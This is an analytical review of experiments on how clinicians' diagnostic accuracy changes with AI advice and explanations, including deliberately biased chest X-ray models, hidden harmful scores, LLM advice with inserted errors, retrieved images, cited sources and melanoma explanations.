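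The physicians saw a wider range of diseases, but they also saw only a selection of the AI's mistakes. Of each physician's 12 images, ten showed one of the four main diseases, and the AI had diagnosed eight of these correctly and two incorrectly. Only two images showed any of the 30 other conditions that the AI could recognise, on which its balanced accuracy was 14.1%. A primary care physician using this model in practice would have seen many more errors, and many more kinds of error, than the experiment included.

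Two AI errors per person are also far too few to judge an individual, because a lay person's accuracy in this experiment could only be 0%, 50% or 100% when the AI was wrong.

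## Clinicians advised by deliberately biased models

The physicians in Xu and colleagues' experiment started with so few right answers that bad advice could hardly lower their accuracy. Clinicians in an earlier experiment started with higher accuracy, so bad advice could lower it much more. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (JAMA, December 2023), Sarah Jabbour and her colleagues gave hospital clinicians advice from models that the team had deliberately biased. About half of the clinicians also saw heat maps that exposed the bias. If explanations help users catch an AI's errors, as Ferrario and Loi suggest they might, the heat maps should have helped the clinicians who saw them.

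### The biased models and their heat maps

The clinicians had to diagnose the cause of acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs no longer supply the blood with enough oxygen, in hospital patients. The possible causes were pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lasting narrowing of the airways. A patient can have several of these at once, so the clinicians assessed each of the three separately in every case.

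One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or older. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the researchers had trained it to predict age and presented it to clinicians as a predictor of pneumonia. The model is an extreme example of relying on a shortcut, a pattern that accompanies a disease in the training data without being a sign of it. Jenna Wiens, one of the study's senior authors, gives an example that could arise by accident. If doctors underdiagnose heart failure in women, a model trained on their records could associate being female with a lower risk.

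For a patient with pneumonia, the standard model's heat map coloured part of a lung. On another patient's X-ray, the age model's map coloured the collarbones, chest bones and vertebrae, where low bone density is a sign of age. This second patient did not have pneumonia, but some clinicians diagnosed it.

The second map was faithful but plainly implausible, so clinicians who saw it were in the same position as Ferrario and Loi's dermatologist with his off-target heat map. Jabbour told The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, that her team thought the fault was obvious and had expected participants to notice it.

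### Who saw what

Between April 2022 and January 2023, 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states completed the online survey. The researchers randomly assigned 226 of them to see heat maps with the AI's predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone. Each participant assessed nine short case descriptions (vignettes) with symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. The first two vignettes had no AI predictions and served as the baseline. The next six came with predictions, some from standard models and some from biased ones, and the last came with advice from a hypothetical colleague.

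Average accuracy without AI was 73%. The table gives the changes from this baseline in percentage points.

| Model | Without heat maps | With heat maps | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 | +1.5 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 | +2.2 |

The last column is a fair test of the heat maps because it compares randomised groups with the same kind of advice. The changes from baseline are a little less reliable because the vignettes without AI always came first.

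The difference between the two rows measures the dyad's robustness to this fault. Replacing the standard model with a biased one lowered accuracy by 14.2 points without heat maps and 13.5 points with them. On these figures, if a hospital's model behaved like the standard one for most patients and like the biased one for the rest, the model's benefit would disappear once the bias affected about one patient in five, or one in three with heat maps. Both fractions are rough because they depend on the standard model's small gains.

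Most of the loss with the biased models was in specificity, as one would expect from a model that flags pneumonia in everyone over 80. In practice, the false alarms would lead to unnecessary antibiotics. The 11.3-point loss does not exactly measure the harm done by wrong predictions, because some patients over 80 do have pneumonia and the biased model is right about them.

### A recovery of two points

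The University of Michigan's article concludes that the heat maps did not help clinicians recover from the biased advice. With the heat maps, clinicians recovered an estimated 2 or so of the 11 points, and the difference was not statistically significant. The true effect could be zero, but it could also be several points in either direction.

The size of the study allows a rough estimate of the uncertainty. If each clinician made three diagnoses with a biased prediction in view, each group made almost 700 such diagnoses, and the margin of error for the difference between the groups is about 5 points. The 95% confidence interval would run from about −3 to +7 points, or somewhat wider, because diagnoses by the same clinician are not fully independent. The heat maps could therefore have done anything from causing slight harm to undoing more than half of the damage from the biased predictions.

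A full recovery of 11.3 points lies well outside the range. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the heat maps did not make biased advice safe, though it is only weak evidence that they had no effect. A study would need about 7,500 diagnoses per group, or 2,500 clinicians making three each, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true recovery of 2.2 points.

The same caution applies to the standard model, where the gain was 4.4 points with heat maps and 2.9 without them. This difference of 1.5 points is smaller than the recovery that the university's article dismisses, yet the article describes the gain without heat maps as "only" 2.9 points, implying that the heat maps helped.

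### Explanations, heat maps or clinicians

The experiment can't fully establish whether explanations in general failed, only this kind of heat map failed, or the clinicians didn't know what a biased model looks like.

Participants may well have missed the models' bias because they didn't know to look for it. Healthcare Dive reports that nearly 67% of them did not know that AI models could be systematically biased. A clinician who has never heard that models can rely on shortcuts may see the bones coloured in an explanation and assume that the AI has found something she can't see. To test this, the researchers could have taught half of the participants about shortcuts before the survey. Comparing the third who already knew about AI bias with the others would give weaker evidence, because the two groups may differ in other ways.

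To understand the fault fully, a clinician also had to get from the heat map's coloured bones to bone density, from bone density to age, and from age to the conclusion that the model wasn't assessing the lungs at all. Jabbour and her colleagues suggest that text might work better. A sentence such as "this score depends mainly on signs of old age" would have made these steps unnecessary, but it would have to come from an analysis of the model. If a language model had written a rationale for the diagnosis of pneumonia, as GPT-4V did for Xu and colleagues' classifier, it might have described the lungs and concealed the problem.

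However, a clinician could discount the prediction without understanding the fault, just by noticing that the heat map's colour was outside the lungs, where pneumonia occurs. The result is therefore hard to attribute to the study's design. In real use a shortcut may be much less visible, for example because it lies inside the lung, and heat maps would then be even less likely to reveal it. The result fits Alvarado's doubt that physicians can detect an AI's errors, and it gives regulators a reason not to rely on clinicians' review of explanations as a safeguard.

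The study tested only heat maps, so it doesn't show that explanations in general fail. Its accuracy figures also don't show whether clinicians misread the heat maps or barely looked at them. The participants were younger than average, had no real patient in front of them, and treat patients rather than specialise in reading images, so other clinicians might have understood the maps better.

### Hiding the wrong predictions

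Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked whether clinicians do better when the system hides predictions that are likely to mislead them. This is the strongest later experiment on erroneous advice that I know of, and it comes from much the same team. It was preregistered, used a real model's mistakes, and measured how clinicians did without AI.

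Researchers recruited 259 clinicians in nine US states and used the records of 45 patients with acute respiratory failure. Each clinician treated nine patients, the first three without AI. For the other six, the AI provided scores from 0 to 100 for pneumonia, heart failure and COPD, with no explanations. Three of these six patients had at least one score that the researchers had marked as potentially harmful, nearly always because it was wrong. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all the scores and 134 to see the message "the model defers to you" in place of the marked scores.

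The researchers compared the clinicians' treatments with the diagnoses that several physicians had reached by reviewing each patient's chart. The table covers only the conditions with potentially harmful scores.

| What clinicians saw | Treatment accuracy | Unneeded treatments given | Needed treatments missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| Harmful scores shown | 50% | 55% | 41% |
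| Harmful scores hidden | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Wrong scores lowered accuracy by 12 points (P < 0.001), about as much as the biased models had in 2023, although nobody had designed these errors. The confidence intervals for the individual figures are very wide (47% to 75% without AI, for example), mainly because some patients were much harder to treat correctly than others. The comparison is more precise because it accounts for those differences.

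Hiding the harmful scores brought unneeded treatment back to normal, but clinicians still missed more needed treatments than they did without AI (P < 0.05). They may have taken the message to mean that the patient didn't have the condition, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it didn't mean this. Or the conditions that still had scores may have drawn their attention. Jabbour and colleagues note that, for these patients, missed treatment may do more harm than unneeded treatment.

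The non-significant result needs the same care as the one from 2023, because estimated accuracy was 7 points lower with hidden scores than without AI. The main analysis compares each AI group only with clinicians working alone, so it does not directly test the 5-point advantage of hiding the scores over showing them.

This experiment did not include explanations, but its results are relevant to them. A clinician who disregarded a wrong score because of a heat map would be in roughly the same position as someone who had never seen the score, and participants in that position did not clearly regain their unaided accuracy. They also had better help than any hospital could offer, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which scores to hide.

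The effect of biased advice may depend on the clinician's experience. Seeing the harmful scores lowered accuracy by 18 points among nurse practitioners and physician assistants, compared with 10 among physicians. When the scores were hidden, clinicians who had used decision support tools before returned to their unaided accuracy, but those new to such tools regained only 3 of the 12 points they had lost. This fits the idea that people need to learn how an AI fails. However, the experienced users were also older and more often physicians, and the researchers did not test these subgroup differences for significance.

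### Wrong advice from language models

Language models give advice in fluent prose, which could make their errors more persuasive. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. One group was offered error-free recommendations, while the other was offered recommendations with deliberate errors for three of the six vignettes.

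Three physicians who didn't know the group assignments scored each participant's reasoning. The average score was 84.9% in the group given error-free advice and 73.3% in the group given flawed advice on half of the vignettes. The adjusted difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Since both groups had error-free advice on the other half, the difference on the vignettes with flawed advice was probably about twice as large.

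Some of this gap reflects the lack of correct advice rather than over-reliance. The control group had correct advice on those three vignettes, while a physician who spotted every error in the biased advice would still have had to solve them without that help. A third group without AI would have shown how much of the gap came from following bad advice. All the physicians in the trial were trained, so it shows that 20 hours of training does not eliminate over-reliance, but not whether the training reduces it.

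*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports a closer parallel to the heat map experiment. Physicians saw a language model's answer and then its chain of thought, the written steps leading to that answer. When the answer was biased, their own answers often stayed the same or got worse, and seeing the steps did not reduce this effect. The odds ratio was 45.9 before they saw the steps and 54.2 afterwards, but the interval for the second figure runs from 7 to almost 7,000, so the steps could have helped or hurt considerably. The measure also groups unchanged answers with worse ones, although some of the unchanged answers may have been right.

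Direct warnings have better support. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 preprint, tested 72 AI-trained physicians on six vignettes with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice again contained deliberate errors in three vignettes. One group also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light and accuracy rating based on ratings by three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher (1.4 to 13.9). A red light needs no interpretation, unlike the coloured bones. But other models may detect inserted errors more easily than errors they would make themselves, so the warnings could be less useful against ChatGPT's natural mistakes.

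### How often clinicians follow wrong advice

The harm from wrong advice varies widely between experiments. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one in which Dratsch and colleagues told 27 radiologists that an AI had rated each of 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious the image looks. The first ten ratings were all correct, to make the system credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the rating was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The initial correct advice may have made the later errors much more dangerous, which is a problem for any hospital whose AI works well at first.

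Dermatologists in another experiment rarely followed the AI. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper et al., 2025) reports how 223 of them classified images of skin lesions before and after seeing an AI's advice. They kept 487 of the 569 right answers that the AI contradicted, a relative self-reliance of 85.6%. But when they were wrong and the AI was right, they switched to its answer in only 139 of 1,384 cases, a relative AI reliance of 10.0%. Their high self-reliance is therefore weak evidence that they could detect the AI's errors.

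The clinicians' accuracy still rose by about 1 point, because the AI's advice had more than twice as many chances to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. They rejected most of the AI's wrong advice because they rejected most of its advice in general, so a study that gave them only wrong advice would have made them look excellent at judging it.

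## Chest X-rays read with correct and incorrect explanations

Jabbour and colleagues' heat maps showed clinicians fairly accurately what each model relied on. In ordinary use, explanations can also be wrong, and not always in the same cases as the diagnosis. An AI can name the right disease but support it with a false statement about the image, or name the wrong disease but point to a real abnormality. Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) studied both situations in *Fool Me Once* by having radiologists score the AI's advice and its explanation separately.

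### Eighty images, four conditions

The participants were 85 medical students and doctors, mostly from the United Kingdom and Romania. They had trained in reading chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. For each image, the AI suggested one finding, such as pneumonia or atelectasis (the collapse of part of a lung), and the participant rated it as not present, maybe present or definitely present. Each participant judged 80 images, and the AI was right about 70% of them.

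Twenty images came with the AI's suggestion alone, 20 with a Grad-CAM heat map, 20 with a short written explanation and 20 with both. The researchers rotated the images through the four conditions so that each image appeared equally often in every condition. The same classifier made all the suggestions, but the researchers told participants that they were working with four different AIs so that opinions formed in one condition would not carry over to the next.

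The researchers trained a language component of the same network on sentences from real radiology reports, and it generated the text from the image and the predicted finding. The text was therefore more closely linked to the classifier than the rationales GPT-4V generated for Xu and colleagues' lay participants. But because it was still based on the prediction, it supported a wrong finding when the prediction was wrong.

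### Scoring the explanations

Three radiologists judged whether each suggested finding was present, and their majority vote served as the reference standard. They also rated the correctness of each heat map, text and combination of the two from 1 to 7. They rated how correctly the explanation accounted for the finding when the AI was right, and how correctly it highlighted features that would be relevant to the AI's suggestion when the AI was wrong. An explanation of wrong advice could therefore score highly by describing things that were really in the image.

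In Lago and colleagues' terms, this measure is closest to plausibility and doesn't test fidelity.

The reference standard was fairly weak. Pairs of radiologists scored only 0.45 to 0.50 for agreement on whether findings were present, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers had already removed images that one radiologist marked "not present" and another "definitely present".

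Kayser and colleagues split the explanations at the median score and named the four combinations of advice and explanation. The table gives their example of each.

| | Lower-scoring explanation | Higher-scoring explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI right | *Confusing:* the AI correctly suggests aspiration (inhaled material in the lungs), but participants do worse than without an explanation | *Convincing:* the AI correctly suggests pneumonia, and participants do well |
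| AI wrong | *Revealing:* the AI wrongly suggests atelectasis, and the poor explanation helps participants notice | *Misleading:* the AI wrongly suggests alveolar haemorrhage (bleeding into the air sacs), and participants tend to agree |

### Effects on accuracy

Accuracy across all images did not differ significantly between the four conditions. Differences appeared only when the cases were split by whether the advice and the explanation were correct.

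| Cases | Comparison | Difference in accuracy (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI wrong | Text alone vs heat map alone | −6.2 |
| AI wrong | Text alone vs both | −7.3 |
| AI right, lower-scoring explanation | Text alone vs heat map alone | +6.6 |
| AI right, lower-scoring explanation | Text alone vs both | +5.7 |
| Convincing or revealing explanation | Both vs no explanation | +6.3 |
| Convincing or revealing explanation | Both vs heat map alone | +4.5 |
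| Convincing or revealing explanation | Both vs text alone | +7.1 |

Text explanations alone made participants more likely to agree with the AI. They agreed in 67.3% of cases, compared with an average of 63.8% in the other conditions. This helped when the AI was right but its explanation was poor, and hurt when the AI was wrong. When the advice was wrong and the explanation scored higher, participants were 10.1 points more likely to agree if they saw text than if they saw no explanation.

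Participants also overrated the AI with text. They estimated that the AI with heat maps was 17% less accurate, although the two were equally accurate and the radiologists had generally scored the heat maps higher.

When correct advice came with a good explanation, or incorrect advice with a poor one, participants did best with text and a heat map together. They were right about 84% of the time with both, 79% with the heat map alone, 77% with no explanation and 76.5% with text alone. Perhaps the heat map showed them where to look for what the text described. When the quality of the explanation did not match the correctness of the advice, heat maps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points, and the combination lowered it by 3.9 (P = 0.06).

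Some of these differences were no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but the benefit of the combination in matching cases remained significant. The AI was wrong about only 24 images, so the result for misleading text comes from about a dozen images at most. The variance in accuracy was also about five times as large between images as between participants, so recruiting more participants would not have made up for the small number of AI errors.

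The comparisons between text, heat maps and no explanation are fair because the same images appeared in every condition. Comparing good explanations with poor ones is less reliable, because a faint pneumonia might both lead the network to produce a poor explanation and be hard for a person to see. Participants would then do badly on that image whatever the explanation. A stronger test would show everyone the same image and advice, and randomly give half of them a good explanation and half a poor one.

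### True statements that support a wrong diagnosis

Many features of an X-ray fit more than one disease. For example, the researchers told participants in their instructions that opacities (white patches) at the base of both lungs "may represent atelectasis or pneumonia". Suppose a patient has atelectasis, but the AI suggests pneumonia because of these opacities. A doctor looks for the opacities, finds them and concludes that the AI has read the image well. She has checked the explanation correctly, but the opacities would be there with either disease, so finding them is little reason to prefer pneumonia.

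A poor explanation of correct advice causes the opposite mistake. If the AI correctly suggests pneumonia but the heat map highlights the patient's shoulder, a doctor who reasons like Ferrario and Loi's dermatologist will reject the diagnosis. The explanations in this experiment scored much lower when the AI was wrong, so a poor explanation was a useful warning of an error, although it sometimes accompanied correct advice.

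Participants seem to have found this warning easier to use with heat maps than with text. When they correctly rejected the AI's advice, the lower the radiologists had scored a heat map, the more useful participants rated it. Ratings of text and of the two combined did not follow this pattern.

### Robustness to explanation errors

With explanations of varying quality, the dyad has four conditional accuracies instead of two. Let q₁ be the share of right advice that comes with a good explanation, and q₀ the share of wrong advice that does. The dyad's accuracy is then

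A = p[q₁a₁₁ + (1 − q₁)a₁₀] + (1 − p)[q₀a₀₁ + (1 − q₀)a₀₀]

As before, p is the AI's accuracy. The first subscript of each *a* is 1 if the AI is right, and the second is 1 if the explanation is good.

In an invented example, users are right in 95% of cases with a convincing explanation, 85% with a confusing one, 50% with a revealing one and 30% with a misleading one. The table shows what happens if the AI becomes less accurate, or if the developer instead installs a language model that writes better explanations for both right and wrong advice.

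| | At first | Less accurate AI | Better-written explanations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI accuracy | 80% | 70% | 80% |
| Right advice with a good explanation | 80% | 80% | 95% |
| Wrong advice with a good explanation | 30% | 30% | 90% |
| Dyad accuracy when the AI is right | 93.0% | 93.0% | 94.5% |
| Dyad accuracy when the AI is wrong | 44.0% | 44.0% | 32.0% |
| Dyad accuracy overall | 83.2% | 78.3% | 82.0% |

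The better-written explanations lower the dyad's accuracy by 1.2 points, although the AI makes the same errors. A hospital that monitored the AI's accuracy and the average quality of its explanations would see no change in the first and an improvement in the second. The gap between q₁ and q₀, which is what helps the user, shrinks from 50 points to 5.

Robustness to AI errors and robustness to explanation errors are therefore separate quantities. A test of robustness to AI errors has to hold q₁ and q₀ constant, because a change in either would affect the dyad's accuracy even if the AI made no more errors.

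### The verification account

The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026) covers 13 studies of how explanations affected clinicians' performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found harm.

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the user verify the AI's answer. Their main example is an AI that reports whether a maze has a route from entrance to exit. Without an explanation, the user must trust the AI or solve the maze herself. If the AI also draws the route, she can check within seconds whether it crosses a wall, which is faster than finding a route herself.

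Fok and Weld expect that drawing 90% of the route would still help the user check the answer, because she would have only a short stretch left to solve. But they expect a single route to help little if the question is which of three exits is nearest, because she would still have to find the other two routes. Diagnosis is often more like comparing exits, as with the opacities that fit both pneumonia and atelectasis.

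If users could check every answer perfectly, they would accept all the AI's right answers and solve the remaining cases themselves. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that is right only 10% of the time. A user who is right 80% of the time alone would reach 82% with it, and one who is right 50% of the time would reach 55%. Even a bad AI would not lower accuracy, because users would do as well on the cases it got wrong as they do alone. Researchers can test this account by measuring whether wrong advice lowers accuracy below the unaided level by less when users can check it better.

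It also makes fidelity much less important than Lim and colleagues think. A route through the maze is equally easy to check whether or not the AI used it to reach its answer. Fok and Weld therefore consider fidelity largely irrelevant to a single decision, although they accept that it can help users learn over time what an AI is good at.

Fok and Weld sort 29 results from earlier experiments. They judge that the explanation allowed verification in five, and in all five the person and AI together did better than either alone. Explanations did not clearly produce this result in any of the other 24. But Fok and Weld made these judgments themselves, after the results were published. They count a written rationale about a long document as unverifiable in one experiment and an interactive rationale for a similar task as verifiable in another. Only one of the 29 results, on treating sepsis, comes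 from medicine.

The chest X-ray experiment fits the account fairly well. Fok and Weld had already described an AI that is wrong for a credible reason and one that is right for the wrong reason, which match Kayser and colleagues' misleading and confusing cases. The explanations also didn't make checking quicker. Participants took an average of 36.0 seconds per image without an explanation, 39.6 with a heat map, 42.8 with text and 43.1 with both, and the explanations didn't make them more accurate overall. However, nobody read the images without AI advice, so the experiment can't show whether any of the explanations kept participants as accurate when the AI was wrong as they would have been unaided.

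### Retrieved images as a check

*2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues, 2024) presents an explanation designed to help physicians verify the AI's diagnosis. Next to the diagnosis, the physician sees four X-rays that other physicians have confirmed as examples of that disease. She can compare them with her patient's image instead of trying to work out how the AI reached its diagnosis.

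The researchers tested this on 69 physicians, 25 of them radiologists. Each diagnosed 12 chest X-rays by choosing from 14 options. They read three of the images without AI, three with the AI's diagnosis, three with the diagnosis and an optional heat map, and three with the diagnosis and the retrieved images. The AI diagnosed two-thirds of the images correctly. The last column of the table combines the two conditional accuracies in that proportion.

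| What physicians saw | AI right | AI wrong | All cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 45% | 24% | 38% |
| AI's diagnosis | 64% | 27% | 52% |
| Diagnosis and heat map | 65% | 25% | 52% |
| Diagnosis and retrieved images | 69% | 27% | 55% |

The 70% that the paper reports as overall accuracy with retrieved images covers only the cases where the AI was right. Over all cases, physicians with retrieved images were right about 55% of the time, compared with 67% for the AI. When the AI was right, they were 5 points more accurate than physicians who saw only the diagnosis, but they had no advantage when it was wrong. The confidence intervals for the individual figures extend 12 points or more in each direction, so the 5-point difference could easily be chance.

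Wrong advice did not lower accuracy below the unaided level, as the verification account predicts when users have a good way to check the advice. But the same was true for physicians who saw only the AI's diagnosis and had nothing to check it with, so the retrieved images don't explain the result. Accuracy also had little room to fall, as with Xu and colleagues' physicians. In each condition, physicians made 69 decisions with wrong advice, and at the unaided rate they would have got only about 17 of them right.

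Solomon and colleagues emphasise that retrieved images helped most when physicians had low confidence. Accuracy in these cases was about 30% with retrieved images, compared with 15% with the diagnosis alone and 10% with heat maps. But physicians rated their confidence after seeing the advice, so the low-confidence cases in one condition may have been easier than those in another. The researchers didn't measure time, so they couldn't tell whether comparing images is faster than making the diagnosis from scratch.

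One weakness of the design is that, as in Xu and colleagues' system, all the retrieved images show the disease that the AI has predicted. Users could check the prediction better if they saw examples of the two or three most likely diagnoses.

Physicians may also be slower to trust retrieved images than explanations of the patient's own image. In another experiment, 220 physicians each read eight chest X-rays with one of these two kinds of explanation, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists prefer local AI advice over global*. Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues (2024) report in *Care to Explain* that physicians trusted explanations of the patient's own image more, whether or not the advice was correct. If the explanations had helped physicians check the advice, trust should have depended on whether the advice was correct.

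### Sources that physicians could read

Citations are closer to the maze, because a physician can check whether a cited passage supports the AI's answer. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested this with written dermatology questions. (Chanda also led the 2024 melanoma experiment.) The assistant, CORA, searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and links its answers to the passages it finds. Forty-six physicians answered 16 questions each, first alone and then with CORA's answer and sources. Before giving their final answer, they rated whether each source supported CORA's answer.

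The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The counts imply that CORA alone was right about 87.5% of the time, so the physicians would have done better by accepting all its answers. Whether they changed their minds depended heavily on what they thought of the sources.

| | At least one source seemed to support CORA | No source did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CORA right, physician wrong at first: switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
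| CORA wrong, physician right at first: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

The physicians clearly used the sources, but the sources were a poor check on CORA's errors. When CORA was right and the physicians had been wrong, they found support for its answer 71% of the time (121 of 171). When CORA was wrong and they had been right, they still found support 48% of the time (23 of 48). Even careful checking offers little protection when nearly half of these wrong answers appear to have support.

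These figures don't prove that the sources caused the changes. Physicians who already found CORA's answer convincing may have been more inclined to think the sources supported it, even though the researchers told participants to rate the sources independently of the answer. Nobody saw CORA's answers without sources, so the experiment couldn't measure how much the sources added to accuracy. The result on wrong answers comes from only 48 decisions, but the difference between 34.8% and 92.0% is too large to plausibly be due to chance.

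### Four formats and two levels of reliability

In the most recent experiment, *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* (Chu, Chen and colleagues, published on 24 September 2026), 22 general practitioners diagnosed lung lesions with a prototype conversational AI. The experiment varied how often the AI was wrong and whether it explained its diagnosis with a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or highlighted text. Each physician diagnosed 40 cases. For each format, they had one block of five cases with a more reliable AI and another with a less reliable AI. They had up to 90 seconds to read each patient's records, then saw the AI's advice and chose from three diagnoses.

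| Format | Accuracy | Time, more reliable AI | Time, less reliable AI | Mental effort | Trust (out of 5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decision tree | 97.3% | 79.0 s | 107.0 s | 6.87 | 4.05 |
| Flowchart | 95.5% | 98.8 s | 112.6 s | 8.35 | 3.53 |
| Table | 96.8% | 85.2 s | 91.1 s | 7.34 | 3.02 |
| Highlighted text | 96.4% | 87.3 s | 96.1 s | 7.92 | 4.17 |

The format made no significant difference to accuracy. The physicians were right significantly more often with the more reliable AI (97.5% of cases) than with the less reliable one (95.5%). But these percentages amount to only about 31 wrong answers in 880 decisions, 11 with the more reliable AI and 20 with the other. With six to ten wrong answers per format, the experiment could have detected only a very large effect of format on accuracy. Chu and colleagues acknowledge that the high accuracy and the choice of only three answers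 may have hidden differences.

The small loss of accuracy may reflect good robustness to AI errors, or the cases may just have been easy enough for the physicians to solve from the records. The study had no condition without AI and none without an explanation, and the article doesn't report how often each version of the AI was wrong or give accuracy separately for right and wrong advice. It therefore provides no estimate of a₀. The researchers also didn't vary the correctness of the explanations separately from that of the advice, so the study didn't test robustness to explanation errors.

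Trust depended more on the AI's reliability than on format, averaging 4.66 with the more reliable AI and 2.72 with the less reliable one. Physicians trusted highlighted text most of the four formats. Eight physicians liked it best, compared with five for the decision tree, even though the decision tree required less mental effort.

The unreliable AI slowed the physicians more than it reduced their accuracy. They took about 14 seconds longer per case with it on average, and 28 seconds longer when the explanation was a decision tree, which went from the fastest format to the second slowest. One explanation, based on the verification account, is that a decision tree is quick to check when the AI is right, but a physician who finds a mistake has to work out the diagnosis herself. The article gives only average times for each condition, so the extra seconds could also come from physicians checking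 every suggestion more carefully after noticing a few errors.

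## Specialists whose accuracy rose with explanations

In the experiments so far, explanations seldom made a clear difference to overall accuracy, but they did in two recent studies of specialists working in their own field. One tested dermatologists diagnosing melanoma, and the other tested radiologists advised by a language model.

### The same lesions with and without explanations

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) followed up the 2024 melanoma experiment, in which explanations had raised clinicians' trust but not significantly raised their accuracy. The researchers recruited 76 dermatologists, ranging from assistants to clinic directors. Each diagnosed 16 magnified photographs of skin lesions, eight melanomas and eight nevi, with biopsy results as the reference standard. In the first round, the dermatologists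 saw each image with the AI's diagnosis. At least two weeks later, they saw the same images in the same order, with both the AI's diagnosis and an explanation. The researchers didn't tell them that the images were the same.

Each explanation named a feature and outlined it on the image, as in the 2024 study. The features that Chanda and colleagues listed for that study are quite precise. For example, finger-like projections at the edge of a lesion are a sign of melanoma if they occupy only part of the circumference, but of a nevus if they go all the way round.

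Average balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% (95% confidence interval 77.0 to 82.6) to 82.7% (80.3 to 85.0). The gain of 2.8 points was statistically significant (P = 0.013), and the reported statistics imply a 95% confidence interval of about 0.6 to 5.0 points for it. The gain is equivalent to each dermatologist classifying slightly less than half an image more correctly, on average. Accuracy rose for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22.

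The gain in 2024 was only 0.9 points, and Chanda and colleagues suggest several reasons why it was smaller than in the newer study. The newer AI had a balanced accuracy of 86.5% in testing, compared with 81% for the older one. Participants in the newer study only had to diagnose the lesion, whereas in 2024 they also had to rate their confidence and trust. The newer AI also showed only its most confident explanation, while the older one listed every feature it detected, including doubtful ones.

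Any of these could matter, but the two results may differ only by chance. They differ by 1.9 points, with an interval of about −1 to 5. Averaging the two, with more weight on the more precise one, gives a gain of about 1.7 points (0.3 to 3.1).

### When the AI was wrong

The article doesn't give the dermatologists' accuracy separately for right and wrong advice. Chanda and colleagues write that they found no significant difference between the rounds in cases where the AI was wrong, but this sentence is in the results on eye movements and probably refers to eye movements.

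Their other figures allow a partial answer. With only two possible diagnoses, either the dermatologist or the AI is right whenever they disagree. One group of 25 dermatologists made 400 diagnoses in each round. They agreed with the AI 342 times without explanations and 355 times with them, and their accuracy figures correspond to 336 and 345 correct diagnoses. If the AI gave the same diagnoses in both rounds, the 13 extra agreements and 9 extra correct diagnoses mean that the dermatologists accepted right advice 11 more times and wrong advice 2 more times with explanations.

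If the AI was right on 86.5% of these images, the group's accuracy with explanations rose from about 90% to 93% when the AI was right and fell from about 44% to 41% when it was wrong, which is a good trade-off. The fall was only two decisions, so it could easily be chance, and the group's overall gain of 2.3 points was not significant either (P = 0.31).

The other 51 dermatologists gained 3.2 points in accuracy (P = 0.018). Counts of their agreement with the AI cover fewer than half of their diagnoses, and in those cases agreement hardly changed, from 302 to 303 out of 353. If these cases are typical, the group followed the AI about as often as before but chose better when to follow it, which would be the selectiveness Ferrario and Loi hoped for. This result is only a hint, though, because the accuracy figures and the agreement counts cover different sets of diagnoses.

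### Practice as a rival explanation

Every dermatologist saw the explanations in the second round, so part of the gain could come from practice. They were also seeing the AI's diagnosis of each lesion for the second time, which might have made it more persuasive. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that some may have been more careful in one round than the other.

Their main defence is that physicians are poor at recognising medical images they have seen before, according to studies in radiology. The average gap of three weeks also makes it unlikely that many dermatologists remembered particular lesions. But a dermatologist can get better at using an AI without remembering any image. Many participants may also have practised with this kind of explanation before, since at least 30 clinicians credited in the 2025 article are also credited in the 2024 one.

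A practice effect of one or two points would make the result unconvincing. The researchers could have checked for this by randomly assigning half the dermatologists to see the images a second time without explanations. Since they did not, I would treat the gain as promising but not established.

### What the eye movements showed

The researchers also tracked where the dermatologists looked, as a sign of mental effort. The group of 51 used webcams at home, and the group of 25 wore an eye tracker. The software counted fixations, moments when the eyes rest on one point. These lasted about 0.3 seconds on average.

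| | Fixations without explanation | Fixations with explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dermatologist agreed with the AI | 14.2 | 16.7 |
| Dermatologist disagreed with the AI | 19.6 | 22.7 |

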